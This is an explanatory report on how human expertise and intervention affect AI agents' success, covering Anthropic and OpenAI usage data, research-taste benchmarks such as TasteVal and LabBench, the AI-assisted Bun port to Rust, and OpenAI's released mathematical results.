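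The researchers compared similar tasks and broadly similar occupations. They counted a session as a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained strong evidence, such as passing tests.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Judged a failure with no code written, among sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

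Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Some knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to direct the agent well, and deep expertise adds less. In centaur chess, by contrast, a player's own strength made almost no difference to the chance of winning. But a coding agent may depend on its user to define success, which the rules of chess already do for an engine.

The advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a smooth session may make the user look more expert. People who ask for tests also leave more evidence of success, which affects the first row most. The study can't show how well the same person would have done with more knowledge.

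More expert users also got more work out of each message. A novice's message led to about five actions on average, and an expert's led to 12. Part of this gap comes from differences in the tasks. After adjusting for the type and value of the work and several other factors, each step up the scale raised the number of actions by 9%, or about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. Anthropic's researchers also found that, among sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a verified success rate within seven percentage points of the group that includes software engineers.

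### Research tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI measures how often agents complete work for its own researchers without a person stepping in. The estimates below come from its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

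EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. Part of the improvement could come from researchers learning to pick tasks that agents do well.

The remaining 54% of the shorter tasks in October probably weren't all failures. A task that succeeded after a person gave one hint wouldn't count as an unaided success, even if the agent would have succeeded without the hint. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

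Together, the two reports give a rough estimate of how often tasks succeeded with help. If at least 13% of the longer tasks succeeded unaided during those six months, and over half of all successes had help, then more than another 13% succeeded with help. The gain from intervening could be smaller, since some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI changed its method between the reports and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes from the September figure.

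People may have just as much work even when agents complete more tasks alone. Out of 100 two-to-four-hour tasks, the number that agents didn't complete alone fell from 77 in March to 54 in October. A researcher who delegated 43% more tasks in October would still have the same number to rescue, redo or abandon. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an elevenfold increase in daily agent runtime per researcher. Runtime isn't the same as the number of tasks, but people could easily be intervening more often each day, even if they intervene less per task.

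Success also depended heavily on the type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

As in the earlier experiments on handing over tasks, the risk of failure is only a rough guide to where help is most valuable, so people shouldn't necessarily spend nearly all their time on the coding tasks. A missed problem in an expensive training run could do more harm than code that fails its tests, and some coding tasks may be too difficult for a brief intervention to help.

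### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

A common view is that people contribute most by setting the direction while agents do the work, and current practice roughly fits this view. In Anthropic's study of expertise, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents wrote. These figures don't measure whether people or agents would make better decisions.

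*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing experiments. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and training language models. A model or a person acts as the "Researcher", designing experiments and interpreting the results. The same AI "Coder" runs everyone's experiments, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison much.

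Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end GPU, within a total of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure was how much computing time the Researcher needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needed 20 hours and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and the gap was mostly due to the difference in pay.

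This is strong evidence against assuming that a person should choose the experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn tested people and models separately, so their results can't show whether an occasional suggestion from an expert would help. Efficiency among the leading models has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a suggestion that helps one model may soon be unnecessary.

In the strongest human attempts, people first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment in this way in the transcripts. Researchers could test whether the model does better when an expert tells it to do this in a single message at the start.

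*TasteVal* also comes close to a controlled test of supplying a missing requirement. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the accompanying practice data. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54, and that of the older, weaker Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models were therefore roughly twice as efficient when they had this information, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

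Without the scoring method, the models did worse than the baseline, but this isn't a fair comparison with people, because the experts had the scoring method. Still, many real research projects begin without a clear measure of success, and providing a good one may be among the most useful things a person can do.

*TasteVal* doesn't test whether models can choose problems worth solving, and there is some evidence that they are weaker at this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

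Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The study counted the researchers' preferences as the correct answers, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have picked the project that would have turned out better.

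AI can also have difficulty choosing experiments outside computing. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that existed at 20 decision points in real drug and genomics research, then asked them what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for proposing an equally good experiment that the laboratory hadn't chosen. *TasteVal* is a better test because it measured the actual results of the chosen experiments.

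Reilly and colleagues also report that one-sentence hints showed the agents had the necessary knowledge. This suggests that a very small intervention, just pointing out what matters, can sometimes be enough. But someone writing hints for a finished project can look up what the laboratory did. A supervisor of a live project has to choose a hint without knowing the answer, and a wrong one could lead the agent away from a good experiment.

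OpenAI's researchers seem unsure how long people will keep an advantage in ideas. According to The Rundown AI, they criticised the agents' research judgment in interviews and said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" that the advantage would last. In chess, people also went from choosing moves to choosing engines, and programs later took over that job too.

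### A software port and a set of mathematical results

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described supervising Claude as it ported Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account isn't independent.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would otherwise have needed a year. The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, or nearly 49,000 for each day of the port. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours would get through 28,800. If the Rust version was about as long, one person could hardly have checked it line by line.

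Sumner therefore contributed mostly at a higher level. He was worried about crashes and decided that fixing them was worth the risk of a complete rewrite. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes the project as highly sophisticated, with trial runs and "adversarial review", in which reviewers look for faults in the work. A port leaves fewer requirements to explain than a new program, because the existing program already shows what the new one should do. This may have made it easier for one person to supervise so much work.

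The second project is a collection of mathematical results from an internal OpenAI model. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released the results on October 6, with summaries of the model's reasoning and formal, computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs.

People can usually state a mathematical problem completely in advance, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A model working on one doesn't need a person to explain what a customer wants or decide whether fewer crashes would justify the risk of new bugs. A person could still suggest an idea, but this is much harder when the model is the stronger mathematician.

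Checking can still matter after a discovery. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. A person who finds such an error can improve the result even if they couldn't have discovered it themselves. A person has much less left to correct when a computer has already checked the whole proof.

Neither project had a comparison group. The Bun port happened once, under Sumner's supervision, and OpenAI's results can't show whether occasional hints from a mathematician would have helped the model. Companies are also more likely to publicise projects that succeed, so these cases can't show how often an agent with little or no supervision fails on projects this large.
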